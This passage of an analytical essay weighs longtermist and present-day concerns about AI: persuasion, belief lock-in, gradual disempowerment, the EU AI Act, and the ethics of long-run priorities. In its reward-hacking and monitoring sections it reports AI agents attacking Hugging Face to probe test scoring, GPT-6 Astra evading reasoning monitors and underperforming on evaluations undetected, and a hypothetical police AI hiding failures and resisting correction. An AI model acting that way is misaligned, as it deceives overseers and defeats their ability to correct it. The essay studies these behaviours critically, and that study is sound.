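Their data cover only seven years, far short of a century, and measure unrest rather than whether a regime survives. The Communist Party had governed China for 65 years before the data begin, without facial recognition, so it clearly has other ways of staying in power. Governments also fall because of lost wars, economic collapse and fights over who will be the next leader, which street cameras do little to prevent. The weakest step in the argument is therefore the one from fewer protests to a government that never falls. In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario of permanent authoritarian rule, that step requires advanced AI.

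### How long AI persuasion lasts

On epistemics, Clarke and Whittlestone worry about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and about AI that persuades. If many groups used such tools, people could split into communities that no longer share any trusted source, or stop trusting information altogether. Society might then mishandle a crisis it could otherwise have survived. They think low trust in health advice probably contributed to people refusing vaccines and masks during Covid-19, and they imagine the same happening in a much deadlier pandemic.

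For this to happen, AI's effect on people's beliefs would have to last until the crisis, or something would have to keep renewing it. This looks like the weakest step, and there is now some direct evidence about it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000.

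The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

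In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

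Earlier follow-ups of this kind of persuasion had stopped at one or two months, so ten months is long for this field. But it is less than 1% of a century, and most of the effect had already disappeared by then. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, about 0.3 points would remain after another ten months. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it would, and some small part of the effect may last much longer.

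People talk to chatbots repeatedly, and someone who discussed politics with a persuasive system every week would never have ten months in which to forget. But the beliefs would persist only while the conversations continued and kept pushing in the same direction, so for the effect to last, somebody would have to keep control of the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies that build persuasive systems could gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. An experiment on persuasion can't show how long a company or government could keep that control.

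### Language models and their users' beliefs

Clarke and Whittlestone's most detailed example about values comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A police force trains an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first crime really falls, and the force stops training people to do the same work. Later the system learns to lower the figures by suppressing complaints and hiding failures as well. By the time anyone wants to go back, nobody is left to take over, and the system resists attempts to change it because changes would make reported crime rise. The example starts with a present-day use of AI, but its weakest step is this resistance, which requires a more advanced system, far better at deceiving people than the software police forces use today.

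Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a possibility that involves no deception. Language models learn beliefs and values from what people write. They repeat these to their users, the users become more confident of them, and developers train the next model on what the users write. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence hardly affects. (By "lock-in" they mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

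Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round every person gets a new piece of evidence and also hears the AI's estimate. The AI forms its estimate by combining everybody's beliefs, but people treat it as independent. They therefore count their own evidence twice, the AI learns from their exaggerated confidence, and the exaggeration grows. The group is certain to miss the truth if

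$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where:

- $N$ is the number of participants, so that $N-1$ of them are people;
- $\lambda_1$ is how much weight the AI gives to each person's belief;
- $\lambda_2$ is how much weight each person gives to the AI's belief, with 1 meaning as much as to their own.

At 1 or below, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, the confidence circulating in the loop grows by a percentage each round, while the confidence from new evidence grows only by a fixed amount. New evidence soon has little effect, so the errors in the early estimates persist.

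This is the same kind of threshold as in the example of the jailed man and his son, where a disadvantage lasts only if each generation passes on all of it. Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold easy to reach. With 100 users, values slightly above 0.1 for both weights are enough.

That depends on the AI giving each person the same weight however many users it has. If it instead averages over the $N-1$ people, giving each a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups get larger, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large ones. The lock-in in the model would also end if people's trust in the AI later fell enough to bring the product below 1, as it might after a scandal about a chatbot's accuracy. Their beliefs would then return to the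 truth, because they have been accumulating their own evidence all along.

In a separate simulation, a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own opinions. On every topic, their opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the simulation tested how language models change their stated opinions, and the simulated people had no new facts to consider.

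The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over 12 months. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in the users' messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. They expected this variety to fall over time, and faster after each switch to a newer model version.

The results are mixed. On those subjects, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. But by the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version switches the researchers could test. When they looked at the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between individuals, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them. They describe the evidence as early and say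 they aren't certain why the drops occur.

Twelve months of data cover only 1% of a century, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. The weakest step, however, is inferring a change in people's beliefs from the variety of their messages to a chatbot. Their messages may become less varied because they are using the chatbot for fewer purposes, while their beliefs stay the same. Even if their beliefs did become more alike, they might be converging on something true.

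### Many small harms and one shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues against asking whether each route could lead to a lasting outcome by itself, as this section has done so far. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI build up and gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, which concerns sudden, large-scale events such as a takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, has written that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive moment.

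If Kasirzadeh is right, even a temporary present-day issue can matter in the long run if it does damage at the same time as others. A country that could normally survive a financial crisis might collapse if nobody trusted the news, the government had lost its legitimacy and a third of the workforce had no job.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as authoritarian states, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse. To explain how, she uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect each other. A small failure in one part can grow as it spreads to others,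 and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly, much as the failure of one power station can bring down a grid.

An obvious objection is that societies repair damage. Suppose AI reduces a society's resilience by 2 points a year on a scale of 100, and the society repairs 10% of the accumulated damage each year. The damage stops growing at 20 points, where yearly repair equals yearly loss. If the society repairs only 2% a year, the damage keeps growing towards 100. So a steady stream of harms leads to collapse only if repair is slow or a small amount of damage is enough to cause collapse. Kasirzadeh's best answer is that the harms may weaken repair itself, because AI is damaging the courts, newspapers and elections that would normally correct problems.

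She does allow for some recovery. The line in her diagram of accumulating risk sometimes dips, though it rises overall. But the diagram is only an illustration, and she treats setting critical thresholds as outside the scope of her paper. Without some idea of the rate of damage, the rate of repair and the breaking point, nobody can say whether the problems of 2026 are adding up to a catastrophe or settling at a level people can live with.

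Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so it is unrealistic for society to slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who mentions citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account their resistance only leads the government to watch them more closely, so it too makes things worse.

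The evidence from China supports Kasirzadeh's view. Unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition, which then suppressed later unrest. PATTERN, the federal prisons' risk tool, fits Jedlička's view better, since the Justice Department planned changes to it after complaints. Whether opposition repairs the damage or adds to it probably depends on whether the people in charge have to listen. Jedlička doesn't claim opposition would succeed. He thinks the future could go several ways, and that the mere expectation of advanced AI could set off major social conflict. Such a conflict might stop the slow decline or do lasting damage of its own.

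Kasirzadeh needs a separate argument to show that a collapse would be permanent. Systems analysis can explain why a blackout spreads, but engineers usually restore the power within days. Financial markets also recover from crashes, though more slowly. Her comparison with climate change also suits her case better, because some of its effects may be irreversible, but the reasons for that are physical. To show that a society's collapse would be permanent, she would have to explain why the survivors and their descendants could not rebuild over thousands of years.

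### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, because people would slowly lose influence over the systems that run society. Current trends and incentives might be enough to cause this, without any AI seizing power or any single breakthrough.

Jedlička summarises how this would happen in three parts of society. In the economy, AI would replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and so shape how culture develops. In politics, AI would run an efficient state without real democratic participation. Institutions would keep working but gradually stop serving human interests.

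The state is the clearest example of why this loss of influence might be permanent. A government that lives on taxes from workers, and relies on citizens to staff its offices and army, has to keep enough of them on its side. If AI produces the wealth and does the work, the government no longer has to. Citizens who wanted their influence back would then have little to bargain with, because strikes and refusals to serve would not hurt the government. This is a better argument for permanence than Kasirzadeh's because it gives a reason why the usual ways of reversing the harm would fail.

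This argument is unproven. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. The last step follows only if nobody shares out the wealth that AI produces. Governments could tax it and pay everyone an income, or people could own part of the AI companies. If citizens won rights to that income or ownership while they still had influence, they might slow or stop the rest of the process. Someone who expects the loss to be permanent has to show that citizens would act too late or that governments would later take those rights away.

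The argument also only partly supports the case for present-day issues. In Jedlička's summary, people lose influence as AI becomes more capable than human experts in many connected fields, which is close to the definition of advanced AI. Job losses in 2026 would be an early stage of that process, but they might also be an ordinary disruption like those earlier machines caused. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to watch where such losses lead, but it doesn't follow that the losses so far have taken anything people couldn't get back.

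Jedlička complains about the lack of opposition here, as he does with Kasirzadeh. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. One of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples supports this view but also shows its limits. Japan largely gave up firearms for more than two centuries, so a society can refuse a useful technology for a long time. But it took them up again after 1853, against the values of its elite, because it needed to resist colonisation by Western powers.

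A country that kept people in charge of its economy and government could come under the same pressure if its rivals handed that work to more capable AI. Even if all its citizens agreed to keep people in charge, competition with other countries could force them to hand over the work too. That pressure would be weaker if the rivals accepted similar limits, and Kulveit and colleagues say that preventing this outcome would require international coordination, among other things.

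## The case that work on present-day AI prepares for more advanced AI

Carry-over is the usefulness of work on today's AI systems for more advanced AI. For example, the team that repaired the bias in Broward County's risk score may have left behind a way to audit such programs and an office of trained auditors, which may later help people control far more capable systems. This argument can hold even if today's problems fade and the bias itself leaves no trace after a century.

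Work on present-day AI matters in the long run as preparation for advanced AI only if advanced AI arrives and is as important as longtermists think. By contrast, a nuclear war started by a faulty warning program could do permanent damage even if nobody ever built advanced AI. People who defend present-day work as preparation therefore accept most of the longtermist's premises but dispute what they imply about that work. They have to show that the work will still be useful for very different systems, and that other people wouldn't have done the same thing in time anyway.

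### Norms, research and policy

Baum proposed three routes by which work on near-term AI could also help with long-term AI. The first is to change the profession's norms. He thinks the important division is between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it to benefit society, and he wants more of the second kind. Persuading researchers one at a time is slow, so he would try to shift the norms of the whole field. Most AI researchers work on near-term AI, and he suggests starting with discrimination, military robots or the safety of self-driving cars, because people can care about these issues without believing in speculative future AI.

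Such a norm could influence work on advanced AI in two ways. Researchers who already think about the effects of their work would keep doing so as the AI they work on became more advanced. And some researchers who start to think about ethics may come to care about future generations, which is how many futurists entered the field.

A norm built through work on present-day AI helps with advanced AI only if it lasts until advanced AI arrives. Baum supports the claim that it could by comparing it with the norms against slavery and racism. The norm also has to be broad enough to cover new problems, because a researcher who has learned to test software for racial bias hasn't necessarily learned to check whether a system conceals what it is doing. Finally, researchers have to follow the norm even when their employers would make more money if they didn't.

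Baum's second route is technical research that applies to any AI. Baum (2016) gave an earlier example in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A drone built to kill terrorists should not kill civilians, and a superintelligent computer built to trade on the stock market should not physically attack people. Both machines should reach their goals without harmful side effects, and in 2016 researchers had no general way to ensure this. If one solution worked for both, it would not matter much which machine researchers had in mind when they developed it.

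This route requires advanced AI to resemble today's AI in the ways the research depends on. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel held that creating general intelligence is "qualitatively different" from creating narrow systems, and thought most people working on general intelligence agreed. If he was right, research on narrow systems would teach people little about general ones. Baum includes Goertzel's view in his 2018 paper but doesn't apply this objection to his own proposal.

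The third route is policy. When legislators make rules for today's AI, lawyers have to learn how it works and governments have to hire people who understand it. Governments lacked this expertise in 2016, when Baum complained that computer scientists had less of a tradition of working with governments than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers, and that company salaries kept experts out of public service. He recommended placing scientists in government through fellowships and permanent posts.

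Baum also thinks that a rule can outlast the technology it was written for if legislators keep the wording general. His example, taken from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, is a rule to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society. That rule would never go out of date, but it would be almost impossible to enforce because it doesn't say who decides what is beneficial. An agency that can revise its own rules seems better, but it would need to retain its experts and have legal authority over new systems. A county office that audits bail scores, for example, might have excellent staff but no authority over a company that trains a model in another state.

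How well present-day work prepares for advanced AI depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in five years, many of the same engineers and officials will still be in their jobs, but a new norm will have had little time to spread. If it takes fifty, institutions can mature, but nearly everyone trained today will have retired and the technology may have changed many times. If a safety method has an 80% chance of remaining useful after each major change in how developers build AI, it has about a 51% chance of remaining useful after three such changes and an 11% chance after ten.

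### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Others have since developed Baum's idea that the two camps should stop arguing. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division a mistake. They argue that long-termists should pay attention to present-day issues because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on privacy or bias, in turn, could use the long-termists' forecasts and contingency planning.

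The argument about long-term outcomes relies on path dependence, but a policy that influences every later policy might make them worse instead of better. A longtermist who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to take an interest in present-day work, but she might oppose some of it on the same grounds.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a way for the camps to cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same practical measure without having to agree on why. It is meant for urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas say that such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

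One of Stix and Maas's AI examples is a law that restricts tools for steering what people see and believe. People can support such a law without agreeing on why it matters. Someone concerned about the present may want it because companies profit from manipulating their users, while a longtermist may fear that one generation could use these tools to impose its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas expect similar agreement on disinformation, military AI and the publication of research that criminals could misuse.

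They also have historical reasons for wanting a united front. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which encouraged an informed public debate. Scientists who agreed on concrete goals for arms control helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Researchers in nanotechnology, by contrast, fought in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas suggest, missed a chance to influence policy. But these are only three cases, and the treaty also suited the two governments that signed it. (The United States withdrew in 2002.)

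Agreement between the camps adds supporters to a policy, but it doesn't by itself make the policy useful for advanced AI. A law against mass manipulation would plausibly help with advanced AI. A law on the accuracy of bail scores might attract only one camp, or it might attract both because longtermists can also dislike unfair bail decisions.

Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may break down when AI changes, since nobody has worked out which future cases it covers. It may also stop a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the two sides may agree only on words, such as a principle that developers should act responsibly, which commits nobody to anything.

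A recent example shows this last danger. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that works on present and near-future effects of AI, sets out its position in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of the debate but holds that highly capable models already need urgent governance. Many longtermists would agree with the second claim, but they and AlgorithmWatch might still not support the same rule about, say, when a company must stop training a model. Stix and Maas would want the two sides to agree on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

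### Reward hacking in 2016 and 2026

Technical carry-over is the easiest kind to check because Baum's main example is now ten years old. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways AI systems could cause accidents. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, and so could earn the reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning the office.

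Designers usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that normally goes with it. A robot that uses a lot of bleach has normally done a lot of cleaning, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

In 2016 reward hacking did little damage. Programs that learned to play video games found glitches that let them win. If an advertising system hacked its reward, its owners could catch the fault in testing or replace the system after losing some revenue. Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking could become more severe as rewards grew more complicated and agents acted over longer periods. They also argued that the cases had general causes, so research on those causes might help with many systems at once.

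In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. This is recognisably the cleaning robot's problem, with much greater consequences.

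The description of reward hacking by Amodei and colleagues still applies after a large change in technology. They wrote mainly about systems that learn by trial and error or from labelled examples, and said only that similar issues were likely in other kinds of AI. The agents of 2026 are built on language models. Some of the early tests are also still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of very simple simulated environments from 2017, for language models. It reports that leading models systematically earned high scores on the reward they could observe while doing worse on safety goals hidden from them. Training the models on the observed reward reliably raised their scores on it, but didn't improve their performance on the hidden goals and sometimes made it worse.

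The remedies have done less well. Amodei and colleagues suggested some that they called preliminary, including capping the reward, combining several rewards, and setting trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm if an agent exploits them. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), reward hacking has persisted across generations of models, and each fix tends to lead to new gaming in some respect that nobody was monitoring. If that pattern continues, any particular fix will help little with later models, and understanding why the pattern occurs will help much more.

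Foreseeing a problem is also not the same as being prepared for it. Perhaps companies would have handled reward hacking even worse if nobody had named it in 2016 or built ways to test for it. But other researchers had already noticed it. Amodei and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a circuit that was supposed to keep time turned into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Someone else would probably have described the general problem within a few years, in which case the paper's contribution was to make the description available sooner.

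Amodei and colleagues say that they strongly support work on privacy and fairness, but that their paper is about a different class of problem. Their success is evidence that research on accidents in today's systems can carry over to more advanced AI, but it is much weaker evidence that work on bias, including bias in bail scores, can too. ProPublica did have to check COMPAS against new charges, which are an imperfect stand-in for new crimes, and studying how such stand-ins mislead is similar to studying reward hacking. But this resemblance doesn't show that the methods used to study those stand-ins help anyone control an AI agent.

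### When a safety method depends on how AI is built

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of other software, for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI says this has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo. Developers could use the same method on much more capable models as long as those models also reasoned in readable text. In 2025, however, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

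OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks set by testers.

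This weakens the method but doesn't make it useless. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less there. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

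A change in design could weaken the method further. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the model's internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra's own reasoning less readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

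If companies adopted such a standard and kept to it, the method could last much longer. Whether it carries over to more advanced AI therefore depends partly on choice. Baum's routes also depend on each other more than his separate treatment of them suggests, because here technical research may stay useful only if a norm or law protects it. Harmful norms can also spread, as the experts feared would happen with looped Transformers.

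### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best large test of whether law written for present-day AI carries over to more advanced AI. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI mainly by its use. Its list of high-risk uses included hiring, deciding who gets credit and estimating whether someone will reoffend, so it would have covered a program like COMPAS. Companies that supplied such systems would have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on.

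Legislators added those duties during the negotiations. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a text with provisions on general-purpose AI in early December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it must have started work on them before the release. The final Act came into force in August 2024. It requires companies to document their general-purpose models, and those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

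The EU's AI Act began with uses of AI such as hiring and credit, and it now gives officials some power over the companies building the most advanced AI. The early work may have brought this about sooner. When legislators decided to regulate general-purpose models, they already had a bill under negotiation and people who had spent many months learning about AI. If the Commission had started from nothing in January 2023 and each step had taken as long as it did, the Act would have come into force around May 2026. The Commission could then have begun to enforce the rules on models around May 2028, about 21 months later than it did.

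This estimate could be too high or too low. After ChatGPT, legislators might have moved faster, especially on a shorter bill covering only models. California passed a law on the most capable models in 2025 without first having a general AI law like the EU's, although its legislators could learn from Europe's example. But companies might have blocked a separate European bill on models, in which case the early work gained much more than 21 months.

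The 21 months of earlier enforcement matter to the distant future only if something irreversible could happen in those months, or if the early rules set a pattern that later ones follow. Otherwise the head start has no lasting effect, like repairing a bail score that someone else would have repaired later. Someone who expects advanced AI in the late 2020s can reasonably value those months very highly, but for someone who expects it in 2080, the months themselves matter very little and any lasting effect would have to come from the pattern the rules set.

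To learn more about what the early work contributed, researchers could compare successive drafts to see how much of the text on models came from the text on high-risk uses, and check whether the officials who now supervise models gained their expertise by working on the 2021 proposal. They could ask negotiators, particularly those who opposed rules on models, whether a separate bill would have passed. They could also compare countries. If early work on present-day AI makes later rules possible, countries that already had laws on present-day AI should regulate advanced models sooner, or more effectively, than similar countries that didn't.

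It is harder to show that the rules make advanced AI safer. Good evidence would be a case in which the Commission made a company change or withhold a dangerous model it would otherwise have released. By October 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only about two months.

Because the duties for high-risk uses were postponed, the Commission began enforcing the rules on models first, so it can't have learned how from enforcing the rules on hiring or credit. Whatever carried over came from drafting and negotiating the law. This is narrower than Baum's hope that governments would build competence by dealing with near-term AI, though the delayed duties may still give them that experience.

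### Making rules too early

Some of the same history supports the opposite view, that early rules get in the way. The 2021 proposal relied on what a company intended its system to do. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants, write letters and look for flaws in software, so it doesn't fit a list of uses. Negotiators could add separate duties for such models because the law wasn't finished. If the EU had adopted the proposal immediately, it would have had to reopen the law, and companies that had already paid to comply might have resisted.

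This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. People can't predict a technology's effects well until it has developed, and by the time they can see the effects, it is often too late to change them. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* describes this dilemma and suggests studying what AI might do over the next 5 to 15 years, when its effects are close enough to foresee but not yet entrenched. That is sensible advice for researchers, but legislators would find it hard to follow, since ChatGPT appeared only 19 months after the Commission's proposal.

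Stix and Maas share part of this concern. They accept that early framings of AI can create path dependencies, and that today's rules won't always transfer to new systems. But they think an existing rule, even an imperfect one, is often the second-best tool available and better than waiting for a slow new law. They favour rules that work whether or not AI advances further.

The AI Act has examples of both kinds. Its duty to report serious incidents makes sense however a company builds its models. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. This threshold could become a poor guide if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, but the Commission can change it, which reduces the danger of a bad definition. The objection is therefore strongest against detailed rules that are hard to revise.

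Others worry that early rules use up political will. Stix and Maas say that the opportunity to shape AI policy may be closing, because political moods change and interests become entrenched. They see this as a reason for the two camps to act together now. A sceptic could argue instead that if legislators will pass only one large AI law in a decade, most of it shouldn't be about hiring software.

The EU's record doesn't clearly support the sceptic. Legislators delayed the rules on hiring and credit, while the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. If political support was running out, it ran out first for the present-day part of the law. Support may not have been running out at all, since the Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. But the sceptic is mainly worried about laws that nobody proposes because the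 first one was so unpopular, and there would be very little evidence of those.

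## The case against judging AI work by its long-run effects

Even if longtermists are right that repairing Broward County's risk score will make no predictable difference in a thousand years and won't prepare anyone for advanced AI, it doesn't follow that people should work on something else. Longtermists must also show that people should judge their work by its effects on the distant future. Some people reject this test on moral grounds. Others reject it because they think nobody can apply it, because it suits the companies that build AI, or because they expect an AI catastrophe soon enough to kill people now alive.

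### What people alive today can claim

The inventor Danny Hillis co-founded a company to speed up cancer research, but in 2011 he said his work on a clock designed to run for 10,000 years was more important. Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, accepts that this makes sense by Hillis's standard, since in 500 years everyone the cure saved will be dead and it won't matter when researchers found it. But Karpf has lost friends to cancer and would like the cure soon. A defendant jailed because of a wrong score could likewise want the scoring system fixed soon.

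The longtermist can answer that she counts the defendant as much as anyone else, and that far more people will live in the future. A critic has to explain why the larger number of people shouldn't take priority.

One explanation is that people owe particular things to particular people. A county that jails a man because of a faulty score owes him a correction, just as a borrower must repay a lender even if a charity would make better use of the money. This is a good reason for the county to act, but a weaker one for a graduate who has wronged nobody and is choosing between two careers. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such duties give way when enough is at stake. Most people would lie to a murderer to save ten lives, for example, and the long-run future may contain trillions. Heikkinen (2022) discusses this claim as the "Stakes Principle" in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative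 moral views*.

Another explanation is that the worst off should be helped first. This doesn't justify ignoring long-run effects unless the priority is enormous. On the most cautious estimate, there will be about 12,500 future people for every person alive today. Even if a benefit to someone alive today counted 1,000 times as much as the same benefit to a future person, benefiting every future person would be worth more than 12 times as much as benefiting everyone alive today. The worst off may also be people who haven't been born yet, since life under a permanent AI dictatorship could be worse than a wrongful month in jail.

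Heikkinen's own objection is to adding up benefits to different people. A doctor might have to choose between saving one person from death and curing many headaches. On a fully aggregative view, enough headaches outweigh the death. On a non-aggregative view, the doctor must help whoever has the most to lose, however many others have less to lose. Partially aggregative views allow adding up harms only when they are similar enough, so ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of headaches can.

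Heikkinen compares these views with longtermism by imagining two donors. Lisa has a million dollars for medical treatment. She can save one life now or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over hundreds of years. Sarah can give a million dollars to GiveDirectly, which would transfer cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a tiny chance of greatly improving the lives of a vast number of future people. A longtermist would choose the foundation and MIRI. Anyone with a non-aggregative or partially aggregative view would save the dying patient, and Heikkinen thinks the most plausible views of this kind also favour giving to the poor households.

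Sarah's choice is less obvious than Lisa's because living with safe AI might be as large a benefit as the cash. Heikkinen relies here on an argument by the philosopher Johann Frick. In Frick's example, a million children will die unless they all get the same vaccine, and there are two to choose from. The first leaves each child with a 1% chance of dying, while the second will certainly kill 10,000 children whom doctors can already identify. About 10,000 children die either way, yet the first vaccine seems clearly better. Frick's explanation is that we should compare what each person stands to gain or lose before anyone knows the outcome. By this reasoning, a tiny chance of a large benefit gives a future person only a weak claim.

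Comparing the stakes for each person would favour fixing the tool that scores defendants. In Tarsney's model, a million-dollar grant raises humanity's chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion, which is worth almost nothing to any one person. A defendant with a wrong score, however, may lose weeks of freedom and a job.

But if identifiable victims always came first, we would have to let any number of unknown people die to save one person we could identify. Frick avoids this by treating individual claims as only one factor in deciding what to do. Heikkinen therefore has to assume that giving to MIRI has a higher expected value than giving to GiveDirectly, but not overwhelmingly higher. Many longtermists believe that the difference is overwhelming, so they can reject the example.

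Greaves and MacAskill also point out that small benefits can create duties. Voting or joining a protest does almost nothing for any single person, yet people are sometimes obliged to do so. Heikkinen answers that a partially aggregative view allows for such duties, and only forbids leaving someone to die in order to vote.

The voting example raises a further difficulty. One grant hardly changes anyone's risk, but a law that cut the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point would lower each living person's chance of being killed by 1 in 100. Each person's claim to that reduction may be stronger than a defendant's claim to avoid a week in jail. Someone with a partially aggregative view could therefore favour the repair when donating money but favour the law when serving as a legislator.

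If these moral arguments succeed, they are reason enough to reject the longtermist's advice to work on something else, although none of them shows that the repair has lasting effects. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists should argue against anti-aggregative views instead of trying to accommodate them, because nearly all the projects longtermists recommend resemble Lisa's foundation or Sarah's gamble.

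### What nobody can foresee

*Why I am not a longtermist* (2022) compares forecasts with measurements in physics. Reporting a measurement to three digits is pointless if the instrument is accurate to one, and our estimates of events decades away are at best accurate to within a factor of ten. Bostrom once claimed that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, but nobody can estimate probabilities that small.

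This is a sound objection to Bostrom's sum and to Tarsney's 2 in 100 trillion. It is weaker against someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, since even 0.5% would be alarming.

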